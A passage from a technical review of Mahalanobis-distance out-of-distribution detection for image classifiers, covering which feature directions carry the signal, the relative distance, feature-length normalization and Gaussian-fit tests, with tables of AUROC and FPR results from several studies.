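Leaving out the nine strongest directions cost nothing, and neither did ignoring the labels.

The result was the reverse for classification. A simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy with only the first nine directions, as high as with all 512. With directions 10 to 512 it reached only 20.5%, while guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Kamoi and Kobayashi computed these directions without subtracting the class means, so the matching detection result is in the last row of the table. Directions 10 to 512, though nearly useless for classification, detected house numbers with an AUROC of 93.94%.

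They concluded that MD mostly uses information that the softmax classifier ignores, which differs from the explanation Lee and colleagues gave when they derived MD from that classifier. If so, MD should combine well with a softmax-based score. When Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the full 2018 method for a CIFAR-10 ResNet on SVHN and tested it on TinyImageNet, it had an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 82.9% for the softmax-based score ODIN and 98.3% for the two together. The combination was less successful on CIFAR-100, where adding ODIN raised the AUROC of the original method from 58.4% to 65.5% but lowered that of the single-Gaussian version from 85.1% to 70.0%.

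The nine strongest directions were also useful for detection, since 88.09% is only six points below the full score. The experiment shows that the other directions were sufficient for this one network and this one OOD set, but it doesn't show which of directions 10 to 512 carry the signal.

### Near-OOD images stand out along high-variance directions

Ren and colleagues did the same kind of analysis on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data. Along the 120 directions with the most variance, the OOD images had clearly larger average distances than the ID images. Along the remaining directions, the averages were about the same for both. Those remaining directions still contributed a large part of the total distance, which had an AUROC of 74.98%.

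Keeping only the highest-variance directions improved detection. Adding directions in descending order of variance raised the AUROC to a peak of 79.72% with 76 directions, but adding more lowered it. Removing the highest-variance directions instead reduced the AUROC, the opposite of what Kamoi and Kobayashi had found.

Labels mattered here too. The table compares MD to a single Gaussian on three tasks. The far-OOD result comes from Kamoi and Kobayashi, and the two near-OOD results come from Ren and colleagues.

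| Training data | OOD data | MD | Single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (far) | 93.92 | 93.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 88.49 | 83.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 74.91 | 52.88 |

Without labels, the distance could barely tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, although it had no trouble with house numbers.

### How uninformative directions drown the signal

A calculation shows how much uninformative directions can hurt detection. Suppose the features of familiar images follow a Gaussian in $d$ directions. Each term of MD is then the square of a standard normal variable, with mean 1 and variance 2, so MD has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. Suppose unfamiliar images have the same spread but a shifted mean, and let $\Delta$ be the sum of the squared shifts along each direction, measured in standard deviations. Their MD has mean $d + \Delta$ and variance $2d + 4\Delta$.

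The AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image has a larger distance than a random familiar one. The difference between the two distances has mean $\Delta$ and variance $4d + 4\Delta$, and with many directions it is roughly normal. This gives

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{4d + 4\Delta}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With a total squared shift of 50, the formula becomes $\Phi(50/\sqrt{4d+200})$. For the 768 features of a base ViT, that is about 0.81. If the whole shift lies within 120 directions and the score uses only those, it is about 0.97. The shift is the same in both cases, and only the number of uninformative directions has changed. To reach 0.97 with all 768 directions, the total squared shift would have to be about 114.

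The formula also shows why low-variance directions can be so useful for detecting far-OOD images. Suppose an image type shifts by only half a standard deviation along each of 512 directions. Each direction reveals little by itself, but the total squared shift is 128, which gives an AUROC of about 0.99. Nine of those directions alone would give little more than 0.6. Small shifts add up when they affect most directions, while a moderate shift in only a few is hard to detect because of the variation in all the others.

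Ren and colleagues demonstrated the second case in a simulation. They drew two classes from Gaussians in 1,024 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each. The class means were at −1 and +1 along the first dimension and identical along the others. The OOD points were centred at −3 and +3 along the first dimension, eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. That dimension alone separates the OOD points from the two classes almost perfectly, but MD over all 1,024 dimensions had an AUROC of only 83.13%. The formula gives about 83% for a total squared shift of 64.

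The Gaussian model is too optimistic for real features, however. The Wide ResNet has 640 features, and an AUROC of 74.98% would correspond to a total squared shift of about 35. If all of that shift lay in the 76 strongest directions, keeping only those should have raised the AUROC to about 95%, but it peaked below 80%. Most of the overlap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 must therefore exist in the informative directions as well. Some near-OOD images probably shift very little, and ID test images may vary more than the Gaussian model allows. Removing uninformative directions helps, but it can't fix either problem.

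### Why the relative distance cancels them

The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) removes such directions without anyone having to choose how many to keep. It subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian, whose covariance $\Sigma_0$ equals the within-class covariance $\Sigma$ plus the covariance of the class means. One can always choose coordinates in which both parts are diagonal. Let $w$ be the within-class variance along one coordinate and $b$ the variance of the class means. For an image at position $t$, the coordinate contributes

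$$\frac{(t - m_c)^2}{w} - \frac{(t - m_0)^2}{w + b}$$

where $m_c$ is the mean of class $c$ and $m_0$ the overall mean. If the classes do not differ along this coordinate, then $b = 0$ and $m_c = m_0$, so the two terms are equal and cancel for every image, familiar or not. If the class means are far apart compared with the spread within each class, the second term is small and most of the first survives. The share of the quadratic weight that remains is $b/(w+b)$, which is half when $b = w$ and nine tenths when $b = 9w$.

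In the simulation, the first dimension has $w = 0.0625$ and $b = 1$. For an OOD point, this dimension adds an average of about 65 to MD and 8.5 to the subtracted distance, leaving 56.5. For an ID point, it adds an average of 1 to each, leaving zero. The contributions of the other 1,023 dimensions cancel almost completely, and RMD separated ID from OOD points with an AUROC of 100%.

On the Wide ResNet, RMD raised the AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%, slightly above the best result from limiting the number of directions. Ren and colleagues found that the later directions contributed almost nothing to RMD, as the calculation predicts.

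The means of $C$ classes differ along at most $C-1$ coordinates, so after the cancellation RMD depends on at most nine coordinates for a CIFAR-10 network and 99 for a CIFAR-100 network, however many features there are. It therefore discards the kind of information that Kamoi and Kobayashi found useful for detecting house numbers.

### How far the near–far distinction goes

Comparing the number of directions with the number of classes reconciles the two studies. Nine directions for ten classes and about 120 for a hundred classes are both close to the number needed to separate the class means, so the high-variance directions in both networks probably carry most of the information about class. House numbers differ from CIFAR photographs in their colours, edges and layout, so they can lack regularities that all the training classes share. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same style of small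 photograph, so an image from one may share nearly all the regularities of the other and differ only in its mixture of class-related features.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, give further evidence that the near-OOD signal lies in class-related directions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For each ImageNet class, they picked the 16 directions that its training images activated most, computed a Mahalanobis distance within them using the class's own covariance, and added it at half weight to existing scores. This improved near-OOD AUROC for all 18 scores on all seven networks tested. MD rose from 55.4% to 68.5% on a ResNet-50 and from 79.0% to 80.9% on a ViT. Using 16 random directions instead brought no near-OOD gain over MD on length-normalized features.

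In their results, far-OOD images also differed from ID images in these class-related directions. They mostly did not activate the directions of the class that the network predicted, while near-OOD images activated them much as ID images do. This agrees with the fairly high 88.09% that Kamoi and Kobayashi got from the first nine directions. Far-OOD images can be unusual in both parts of the feature space, while near-OOD images are unusual mainly in the finer pattern within the class-related part.

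There are two stronger objections to explaining everything by whether images are near- or far-OOD. First, the studies used different networks and training sets, so the type of OOD image isn't the only thing that changed. Second, RMD did better than MD on far-OOD images with the OpenOOD benchmark's ResNet-18s, by 2.5 points of AUROC for CIFAR-10 and 13.5 for CIFAR-100. It should have done worse if far-OOD detection relied mainly on directions that don't separate the classes. On those networks, the directions RMD discards must have added more noise than signal, even for plainly different images. Kamoi and Kobayashi's result therefore doesn't hold for every small convolutional network, even with the same training set.

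MD can also miss an unfamiliar input that differs from the training data mainly along high-variance directions. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without ink marks, then tested whether detectors would flag photographs with them. MD's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. To rule out other differences between the images, they recoloured other objects in the photographs, such as colour charts. In the features, the colour difference lay mainly along high-variance directions, which MD gives a low weight. Removing the colour-sensitive directions reduced the gap between red and black ink for several feature-based scores. MD can therefore assign a small distance to an obvious visual difference if the training images already vary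 a lot in the same way.

### Direction by direction on pretrained transformers

Janiak and colleagues repeated the analysis on pretrained transformers with ImageNet-1k as the ID data. For different values of $K$, they computed the FPR using only the $K$ highest-variance directions, and then only the $K$ lowest-variance ones. Some networks came close to their best FPR with few directions, while others needed most of them. The base augreg ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, before any fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, detected unfamiliar inputs best using the low-variance directions.

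Kamoi and Kobayashi's ResNet showed the same pattern, but MD does badly overall on this network. With all directions, MD's FPR on NINCO was 64.1%, against 45.1% for RMD. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, the figures were 40.5% and 42.5%. The low-variance directions therefore worked better than the others in a version where MD was a poor detector, and this ablation doesn't explain MD's success on the fine-tuned version.

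RMD's large advantage before fine-tuning fits the conjecture of Ren and colleagues that pretrained features vary a lot in ways irrelevant to the new classes. Much of the variance in these features may lie along directions that distinguish images within a single ImageNet-1k class. In the CIFAR networks, the high-variance directions also seem to have been the ones that separated the classes, but this need not be true in general. RMD depends on class separation rather than variance as such, so it can reduce the influence of an irrelevant direction however much variance that direction has.

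Janiak and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this interpretation. Fine-tuning tended to increase the scatter between class means while roughly preserving the scatter within classes. This raises the ratio $b/(w+b)$, so more directions help separate the classes and there is less for RMD to correct. EVA-02 shows the same change as the augreg ViT. Before fine-tuning, RMD had a much lower FPR on NINCO than MD (51.5% against 69.1%), and afterwards both had an FPR of about 42%.

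DINOv2, a ViT pretrained without labels, is a clear exception. When Janiak and colleagues tested it without fine-tuning, MD did much better than RMD, with an FPR of 42.4% against 57.7%. Either pretrained features don't always contain irrelevant variation, or RMD's correction also removes something useful.

Janiak and colleagues also compared the average contribution of OOD and ID images along each direction. A large difference didn't guarantee a low FPR. A BEiTv2 transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k had larger differences along many directions than one fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, but was no better at detecting OOD images overall. This can happen because the differences make up only the numerator of the dilution formula, and detection also depends on how much the distances vary from image to image.

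### Should a detector keep or drop the low-variance directions?

Two papers from 2026 reach opposite practical conclusions from this kind of analysis. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) emphasise the low-variance directions. They trained a small autoencoder to compress and reconstruct a frozen ViT's features of familiar medical images. For each new image, they measured the Mahalanobis distance of the reconstruction error vector instead of its length. Over 90% of the error's variance lay in fewer than a third of the directions. For each direction, they divided the average squared error on OOD images by that on ID images. This ratio was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the others. The OOD images in this test were cell samples from a different medical application, a far-OOD case.

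Weighting by variance raised the average AUROC over several medical tests from 81.56% to 86.01%, which is strong evidence for it. The evidence for using reconstruction errors instead of the features themselves is weaker, because MD on length-normalized features already reached 85.34%. On the near-OOD test with cell images, the features themselves did slightly better, at 83.80% against 83.43% for reconstruction errors.

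Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, drop the weakest directions. They reason that a specific task uses only part of a large model's feature space and that MD greatly amplifies the noise in the rest. Their score computes MD from only the strongest directions, keeping enough to account for 95% or 99% of the within-class variance, depending on the shape of the spectrum. They tested it, without fine-tuning, on the image encoders of three models trained on images and captions. The table gives AUROCs in percent with ImageNet-1k as the training data.

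| Encoder | OOD images | MD, all directions | MD, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | near | 64.0 | 65.8 |
| CLIP | far | 77.4 | 82.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | near | 70.6 | 73.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | far | 85.6 | 90.5 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | near | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | far | 82.8 | 90.6 |

The reduced version was better in every row, and the improvement was larger on far-OOD images. If far-OOD images simply showed up along the weakest directions, we would expect the opposite. On the smaller datasets, most changes were below one point, and far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 with CLIP fell from 98.6% to 98.3%.

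These results conflict less than they seem to, because "low-variance" refers to a different range of directions in each study. Kamoi and Kobayashi removed nine directions that held about 70% of the variance and kept the rest. Bolluyt and Comaniciu removed only the final 1% or 5%. It would explain both results if directions with intermediate variance carried most of the far-OOD signal and those with the lowest variance were mostly noise. Neither study tested the intermediate directions on their own.

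A third option, from Guo and colleagues, keeps all the directions but changes their weights for each image. They take the image's component in the low-variance part of the space and lower the covariance along that direction, so that a deviation there counts for more. They leave the high-variance part unchanged. This method outperformed earlier detection scores in most of their tests on CIFAR and ImageNet networks. This is some evidence that the low-variance part contains usable signal, although they also normalized the features, which often helps by itself.

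### What differs between pretrained and from-scratch features

Comparing MD with RMD indirectly tests whether the directions outside the class-separating ones help. When there are few classes, RMD leaves out most of the feature space, while MD uses all of it. On the Wide ResNets trained from scratch, RMD had the higher AUROC on both CIFAR near-OOD tasks, so the additional directions hurt detection overall. On the fine-tuned ViT, MD had the higher AUROC on both. RMD can use only nine coordinates when CIFAR-10 is the training set, so the other directions of the ViT's feature space seem to contain information about even near-OOD images.

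Müller and Hein's CIFAR-100 networks show a similar difference on mostly far-OOD data. MD beat RMD on the two pretrained ViTs and lost on the two ResNets trained from scratch, although it won on the ResNeXt. The DNA results don't fit this pattern, because RMD did far better than MD even though BERT was pretrained and fine-tuned. Pretraining therefore doesn't always leave useful information in the remaining directions.

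A plausible explanation for the difference is that training on a few classes rewards only the features that help tell those classes apart. A network pretrained on thousands of classes has already learned many other features, and some of them may survive fine-tuning. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, tested a version of this idea on eight narrow collections, such as satellite images, tissue samples and photographs of food. They measured MD's errors on images from entirely different domains and on classes from the same domain that they had left out of training. Their FPR is the share of familiar images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, which swaps the roles of familiar and unfamiliar images in the usual definition.

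| Network | Other domains | Left-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.1 | 81.2 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.3 | 68.3 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 25.6 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned with DINOv2 as teacher | 13.9 | 59.1 |

The frozen DINOv2 detected images from other domains almost perfectly but could hardly detect new classes within a domain. Fine-tuning made it worse at the first task and better at the second. On six of the eight collections, the variance of the fine-tuned ResNet-50's features was concentrated in about as many directions as there were classes. The variance in the other directions had shrunk, but they were still useful because OOD images had more energy there than ID images in nearly every test.

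The last row comes from an intervention, so it is more informative than a comparison of published networks. Yang and colleagues removed the class-separating part of DINOv2's features and trained the ResNet-50 to predict the remaining features as well as classify the images. MD improved by about 11 points on both kinds of OOD data. When they fine-tuned DINOv2 itself this way, the gains were only 0.8 and 4.1 points, perhaps because it already contained most of what those features could add.

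This supports the idea that MD needs directions beyond those that classification requires. But the ResNet-50 started from ImageNet weights, so the experiment shows how fine-tuning on narrow data changes pretrained features, not how features learned from scratch differ from them. ImageNet-1k is also far more varied than any of these collections, so a classifier trained on it probably retains many more directions.

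None of these studies ran the same direction-by-direction test on a pretrained network and a from-scratch network of the same architecture, with both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Kamoi and Kobayashi examined one ResNet with one OOD set, Ren and colleagues published their analysis for one Wide ResNet, and Janiak and colleagues included no small convolutional networks. It would be especially useful to compare the two augreg ViTs that have the same pretrained weights but very different results. Measuring $w$, $b$ and the shift of NINCO's images along each direction would show whether the second fine-tuning recipe removed the signal or added enough noise to hide it.

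## Do the features fit the Gaussian model that the distance assumes?

On most networks, the features don't fit the Gaussian model. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) treats each class as a Gaussian with the same covariance, but real feature vectors vary in length far more than this model allows. As a result, MD partly measures length instead of unfamiliarity. Dividing each feature vector by its length lowers MD's FPR on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3% on the base SwinV2. It also closes most of the 38-point gap between the two ViTs that started from the same pretrained weights, but it doesn't close the gap between networks with and without large-scale pretraining.

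### Why Gaussian features should have similar lengths

Müller and Hein tested the two assumptions separately, first that each class is Gaussian and then that all classes have the same covariance. The first assumption has a consequence that is easy to check. The squared length of a feature vector is a sum of squares, one for each direction, and a sum of many independent terms varies little compared with its average. Suppose the features $h$ of a class follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th principal direction and $\mu_i$ the component of the mean along it. The lemma of Müller and Hein states that for any $\varepsilon > 0$

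$$P\left(\left|\,\lVert h\rVert^2 - \left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \lVert\mu\rVert^2\right)\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\lVert h\rVert^2)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where, after simplification,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\lVert h\rVert^2) = \sum_i \left(2\lambda_i^2 + 4\mu_i^2\lambda_i\right)$$

The squared norm of the features is unlikely to be far from the total variance plus the squared norm of their mean. The proof rotates the features onto the principal directions, which makes the coordinates independent and leaves the norm unchanged. It then computes the mean and variance of the squared norm and applies Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability that a variable is far from its mean.

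The base SwinV2 has 1,024 features. If each had a variance of 1 and the class mean had a squared length of 1,024, the squared norm would average 2,048, with a standard deviation of about 78. The norm would vary by only about 2%.

This depends on the variance being spread over many directions. If ten directions held all of it and the mean were zero, the squared norm would have a standard deviation of 45% of its average, even with Gaussian features. A wide range of norms is therefore not enough to reject the model. To account for this, Müller and Hein sampled features from the Gaussians that MD fits, with the real class means and shared covariance, and compared their norms with the norms of the training images' features.

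### How real features depart from the model

On the base SwinV2, the simulated norms stayed close to their average, while the real ones varied widely within and between classes and had heavy tails. Müller and Hein also compared four base ViTs with the same architecture. Only the augreg ViT, on which plain MD does well, had norms that varied about as little as the Gaussian model predicts. The norms of augreg2 varied much more even though it started from the same pretrained weights, so the fine-tuning recipe must have changed the norms.

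Quantile plots gave similar results. Each plot compares the spread of feature values along one direction, after subtracting the class means, with that of a normal distribution. Gaussian values would lie on a straight line. The SwinV2, DeiT3 and augreg2 features had far too many extreme values, while those of the augreg ViT came close to the line. The plots cover only three directions per network, which is enough to show that the first three networks' features aren't Gaussian, but not that the augreg ViT's are.

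For the second assumption, Müller and Hein measured how far the variance of each class differs from the shared variance. Rescale the features so that the shared covariance has variance 1 in every direction. Along a direction $u$, the relative deviation of class $c$ is then $u^{\top}A_c u$, with $A_c = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c - \Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}$. Squaring this and averaging over random directions gives

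$$\mathbb{E}_u\left[(u^{\top}A_c u)^2\right] = \frac{2\operatorname{tr}(A_c^2) + \operatorname{tr}(A_c)^2}{D(D+2)}$$

The final score, averaged over classes, was 0.26 for the SwinV2, 0.24 for DeiT3 and 0.05 for the augreg ViT. The square root of the score is the typical relative difference between a class's variance and the shared variance, which is about half for the first two networks and about a fifth for the third. Sampling error explains almost none of this, because with 1,300 images per class, Gaussian classes with identical covariances would score only about 0.0015. So even the augreg ViT violates the assumption of a shared covariance, though much less than the others.

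### Distance follows the norm

On the SwinV2, images with longer feature vectors had larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not the images were familiar. Müller and Hein found the same pattern on a ConvNeXt and a CLIP model, but not on the augreg ViT.

They then changed the norm directly by multiplying the SwinV2 features of the NINCO images by a constant, which kept their directions the same. They left the ImageNet features unchanged. When they doubled the norm, the FPR fell to zero. At about half the original norm, the detector accepted every NINCO image. It still did so at a norm of zero, where all the images have the same all-zero feature vector.

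MD can score a zero feature vector as in-distribution. For a training image, each of MD's 1,024 terms on the SwinV2 averages 1, so the distance to its own class mean averages 1,024. The distance from the zero vector to class $c$ is $\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. The zero vector therefore scores as no more unusual than an average training image if at least one class mean lies within 32 standard deviations of it, since 32² = 1,024. A training image is typically that far from its class mean because small deviations along about a thousand directions add up. As a feature vector shrinks, its own deviations shrink too, and only the offset of the class mean remains.

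Norm variation makes this worse. If the features of a class differ mainly in length, they spread out along the line from the origin to the class mean. This increases the estimated variance along that line, so the origin is fewer standard deviations from the class mean. Janiak and colleagues also point out that variation in length can dominate the covariance estimate and make the scores of ID and OOD images overlap more.

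But short features can't be the whole problem on natural photographs. Many NINCO images had fairly short features on the SwinV2, but across several networks Müller and Hein found that NINCO images tended to have longer features than ImageNet images, which should make them easier for MD to detect. Familiar images with long features can also make detection harder. They get large distances, and since the threshold has to accept 95% of familiar images, it must be higher for all images.

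The rejected ID images fit this account. With plain MD on the SwinV2, they came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes, compared with 728 with length normalization. Rejecting 5% of the validation images at random would give about 920 classes. A good detector needn't reach 920, because some classes are harder than others, but the increase suggests that plain MD had been rejecting too many images from certain classes because their features were long.

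### Dividing out the length

If variation in the norm harms MD, removing it should help the networks whose norms vary and do little for the augreg ViT. Müller and Hein tested this with Mahalanobis++, which is MD on length-normalized features. The table covers nine base-size networks with large-scale pretraining. "Deviation" is the score for how much the class variances differ from the shared variance, and the FPRs are percentages on NINCO. MIIL is another training recipe for the base ViT.

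| Network | Deviation, plain | Deviation, normalized | FPR, plain MD | FPR, normalized MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augreg ViT | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
| MIIL ViT | 0.12 | 0.09 | 56.2 | 35.4 |
| Augreg2 ViT | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8 | 45.9 |
| CLIP ViT | 0.17 | 0.08 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.17 | 0.11 | 48.7 | 28.8 |
| EVA-02 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 31.7 | 23.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3 | 22.4 |
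| DeiT3 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5 | 38.8 |
| SwinV2 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2 | 31.3 |

The results fit the prediction well. Normalization made the class variances more alike and lowered the FPR on all eight networks other than the augreg ViT. It also brought the features of SwinV2 and DeiT3 closer to a normal distribution in the quantile plots. The gap between augreg and augreg2 shrank from 38.5 points to 10.2, close to the 9.2-point gap for MaxLogit. The second fine-tuning recipe thus seems to have harmed detection in general by about ten points, with the rest of the damage to MD coming through the norm.

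Normalization lowered MD's average FPR across the 44 networks from 53.8% to 42.9% on NINCO and from 42.5% to 34.9% on the five OpenOOD sets. The five-set average fell for 41 of the networks. The exceptions were the base and large augreg ViTs with ImageNet-21k pretraining and the ResNet-50 trained with the newer recipe.

Normalizing the features changes the comparison with logit-based scores. On the 15 transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, plain MD did no better than MaxLogit on NINCO, with both at about 46%. Normalized MD averages 36.2% and beats MaxLogit on all 15. In this sample, distances therefore do better than logits on pretrained transformers once the features are normalized.

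Normalization helped relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) less, lowering its FPR on NINCO from 49.2% to 43.2% over the 44 networks. RMD was clearly better than MD before normalization but only level with it afterward. RMD subtracts a second distance that also grows with the norm, so it was probably already correcting part of the same problem. On the three ResNets trained with the newer recipe, normalization made RMD much worse on the five-set average. On the ResNet-152, for example, its FPR rose from 51.8% to 64.7%.

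Well-behaved norms explain why normalization didn't help the augreg ViTs, but not why it raised their FPR by more than four points. The most likely reason is that feature length held some useful information about familiarity on these networks, and normalization removed it. Janiak and colleagues found the same loss, with five-set FPRs rising from 35.7% to 38.7% on the base augreg ViT and from 25.3% to 28.2% on the large one. Over their 12 selected classifiers, normalization lowered the average FPR only from 37.2% to 36.0%, partly because they did not include the SwinV2 or augreg2. They also found that dividing by a power of the norm, chosen for each network, often worked better than full normalization or none.

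### The older convolutional networks

Normalization also helps the ResNets that gave MD its poor reputation. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) tested it on OpenOOD's CIFAR networks and on a ResNet-50 from torchvision. MSP and plain MD score almost the same on that ResNet-50 as they did in OpenOOD's tests. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

| Network and training data | OOD images | MSP | Plain MD | Normalized MD |
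|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | near and far | 89.9 | 88.1 | 90.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | near and far | 78.7 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | near | 76.1 | 54.9 | 74.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | far | 85.3 | 74.3 | 95.3 |

On the ResNet-50, normalization nearly removes MD's 21-point deficit on near-OOD images and turns its 11-point deficit on far-OOD images into a 10-point lead. MD's FPR over all five sets falls from 83.9% to 45.1%. Much of MD's lag on these networks therefore came from the norm rather than from missing information in the features.

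The CIFAR-100 row also clears up an earlier disagreement. Plain MD's AUROC was 13 points higher on the ResNet-18 that Müller and Hein tested than on OpenOOD's, but after normalization the figures are 81.7% and 82.8%. The two networks' features seem to have been about equally informative but to have differed in how much their lengths varied.

Two transformers from the same library gained less. Kim and Yoon found that FPR fell from 56.3% to 48.3% on a Swin transformer but rose slightly, from 48.4% to 48.9%, on a ViT.

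They also tried subtracting the mean of all training features before dividing by the length. This too gives every vector a length of one, but on the ResNet-50 the FPR was 75.3% instead of 45.1%. So the point from which the lengths are measured matters too. Kim and Yoon attribute the difference to the network's last layer, which sets negative values to zero, so all its features are non-negative and their mean lies far from the origin. A plausible reason this matters is that stronger or weaker activations move a feature vector along a line through the origin, so only dividing by the length measured from the origin removes that variation. On the Swin transformer and the ViT, whose means are much closer to the origin, subtracting the mean made almost no difference.

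### Blank images and noise

The norm, or length, of the features also helps explain MD's failures on the 17 tests with artificial images, though learning rate and weight decay affect these failures too. Bitterwolf and colleagues designed the tests to expose weaknesses that could matter in practice, for instance when a camera fails. They found that the detectors that did best on natural photographs often failed these tests.

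Müller and Hein found that such images often produce short feature vectors. A plain image has little variation for the network's filters to respond to, so the activations are small and the features lie near the origin, where standard MD can accept anything.

Normalization should therefore help, and on many networks it eliminates every test failure. Plain MD failed five of the 17 tests on the base ConvNeXtV2, ten on the base SwinV2 and 14 on the base CLIP model. All three had large-scale pretraining, and normalized MD passed every test on each. Among the 39 networks in the full results, normalization raised the number that passed all 17 tests from four to 19.

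The other 20 networks show that short features aren't the only cause. On the base ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1k, MD failed 16 tests before normalization and 15 after it. On the base DeiT3 without ImageNet-21k, normalization raised the number from 14 to 15. Normalization removes differences in length, so on these networks the features of a blank or noisy image must point in a direction that MD scores as in-distribution. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, normalized MD failed no tests on the ConvNeXt and three on the DeiT3. But pretraining doesn't always prevent these failures, as normalized MD still failed 11 tests on the small DeiT3 and seven on augreg2.

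### The gap that pretraining leaves

Normalization works best when the directions of the features already separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Contrastively trained networks are the clearest case. On the ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1k, normalization reduced MD's five-set FPR from 95.5% to 44.5%. On two contrastive networks for CIFAR-10, it reduced the FPR from 81.8% to 18.6% and from 78.7% to 17.6%, and normalized MD did slightly better than the nearest-neighbour score on both.

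In other cases, large differences between networks remain after normalization. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 that Müller and Hein tested, normalization lowered the FPR only from 79.5% to 72.9%. On the small pretrained ViT, it lowered the FPR from 25.5% to 18.6%. The gap between the two networks was 54 points both before and after normalization, so variation in length explains none of it.

The result is the same for the ImageNet pairs. On the base ConvNeXt, normalized MD has a five-set FPR of 24.3% with ImageNet-21k pretraining and 44.6% without, the same 20-point gap as for plain MD. Over the ten pairs of networks with and without ImageNet-21k, pretraining lowered FPR on NINCO by an average of 16.9 points for plain MD and 19.1 for normalized MD. The effect was also more consistent for normalized MD, whose FPR fell in all ten pairs, by 16 to 26 points in nine of them, while the change for plain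 MD ranged from a slight rise to a 32-point drop.

Pretraining must therefore improve the directions of the features, not just their lengths. This also benefits logits. Across the same ten pairs, pretraining on ImageNet-21k made normalized MD a much better detector but didn't widen its lead over MaxLogit, which was 15.1 points without ImageNet-21k and 11.6 points with it.

### A false model can still give a good detector

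Kamoi and Kobayashi had already rejected the shared covariance in 2020, for a reason related to the problem with norms. A linear head classifies by inner products, which depend heavily on angle, so the features of each class tend to spread outwards from the origin like the spokes of a wheel. Each class then varies most along its own spoke, and no single covariance can describe them all. Kamoi and Kobayashi illustrated this with a two-feature classifier of handwritten digits, where the ellipses of equal Mahalanobis distance clearly don't match the shape of the classes.

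They argued, however, that the misfit mainly affects the few directions that separate the classes, while MD gets its signal from the many others. Their single Gaussian, fitted without labels, is an even cruder model of the features, yet it detected house numbers just as well.

The nine base-size networks in the table also count against the idea that a better Gaussian fit alone makes MD a better detector. The correlation between their deviation scores and plain MD's FPR is only 0.06. Augreg2 has the third-lowest deviation and by far the highest FPR, while the ConvNeXtV2 has the third-highest deviation and the lowest FPR. After normalization, the ConvNeXtV2's class variances fit the shared one worst, but its FPR is still the lowest. Nine networks are too few to rule out a relationship, and the score measures only the second assumption. But the evidence that norm variation harms MD is much stronger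 than the evidence that departures from a Gaussian in general harm it. The scaling experiment and normalization both changed the norms, and no experiment changed the shape of the distribution without changing the norms.

A more flexible model of the features didn't help either. Müller and Hein tested a Gaussian mixture model on length-normalized features, and its five-set FPR averaged 56.3% over the 44 networks, compared with 34.9% for normalized MD. This may be partly because a more flexible model has more parameters to estimate from the same images. Normalized features can't be exactly Gaussian in any case, because the length of a Gaussian vector always varies a little.

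Weighting each direction by its variance improves detection even on networks where the Gaussian model behind that weighting is wrong. Like normalized MD, cosine similarity ignores length, but it doesn't use the covariance. On the base SwinV2, it accepted 45.9% of the NINCO images, while normalized MD accepted 31.3%. On 42 of the 44 networks, normalized MD had an FPR at least as low as any of the four angle-based scores that Müller and Hein tried.

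## Does it matter how evenly features spread over directions?

Uneven spread doesn't by itself harm the Mahalanobis distance (MD). MD rescales each direction by its variance, so stretching or squeezing the features in any direction and refitting the covariance gives exactly the same scores. Stretching can change the nearest-neighbour (KNN) and cosine similarity scores. This difference helps explain why MD and KNN differ by almost 30 points on one network and agree on another, but it accounts for at most about half of the gap on the augreg ViTs. The strongest known geometric predictor of MD's performance changes when the features are stretched, even though MD's scores don't, so it can't be what makes MD work.

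### Measuring evenness

Features are isotropic if they vary equally in every direction, which means that all the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of their covariance matrix are equal. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, an earlier version of their 2026 study of pretrained transformers, used about ten measures of evenness. Three of them are

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1}$$

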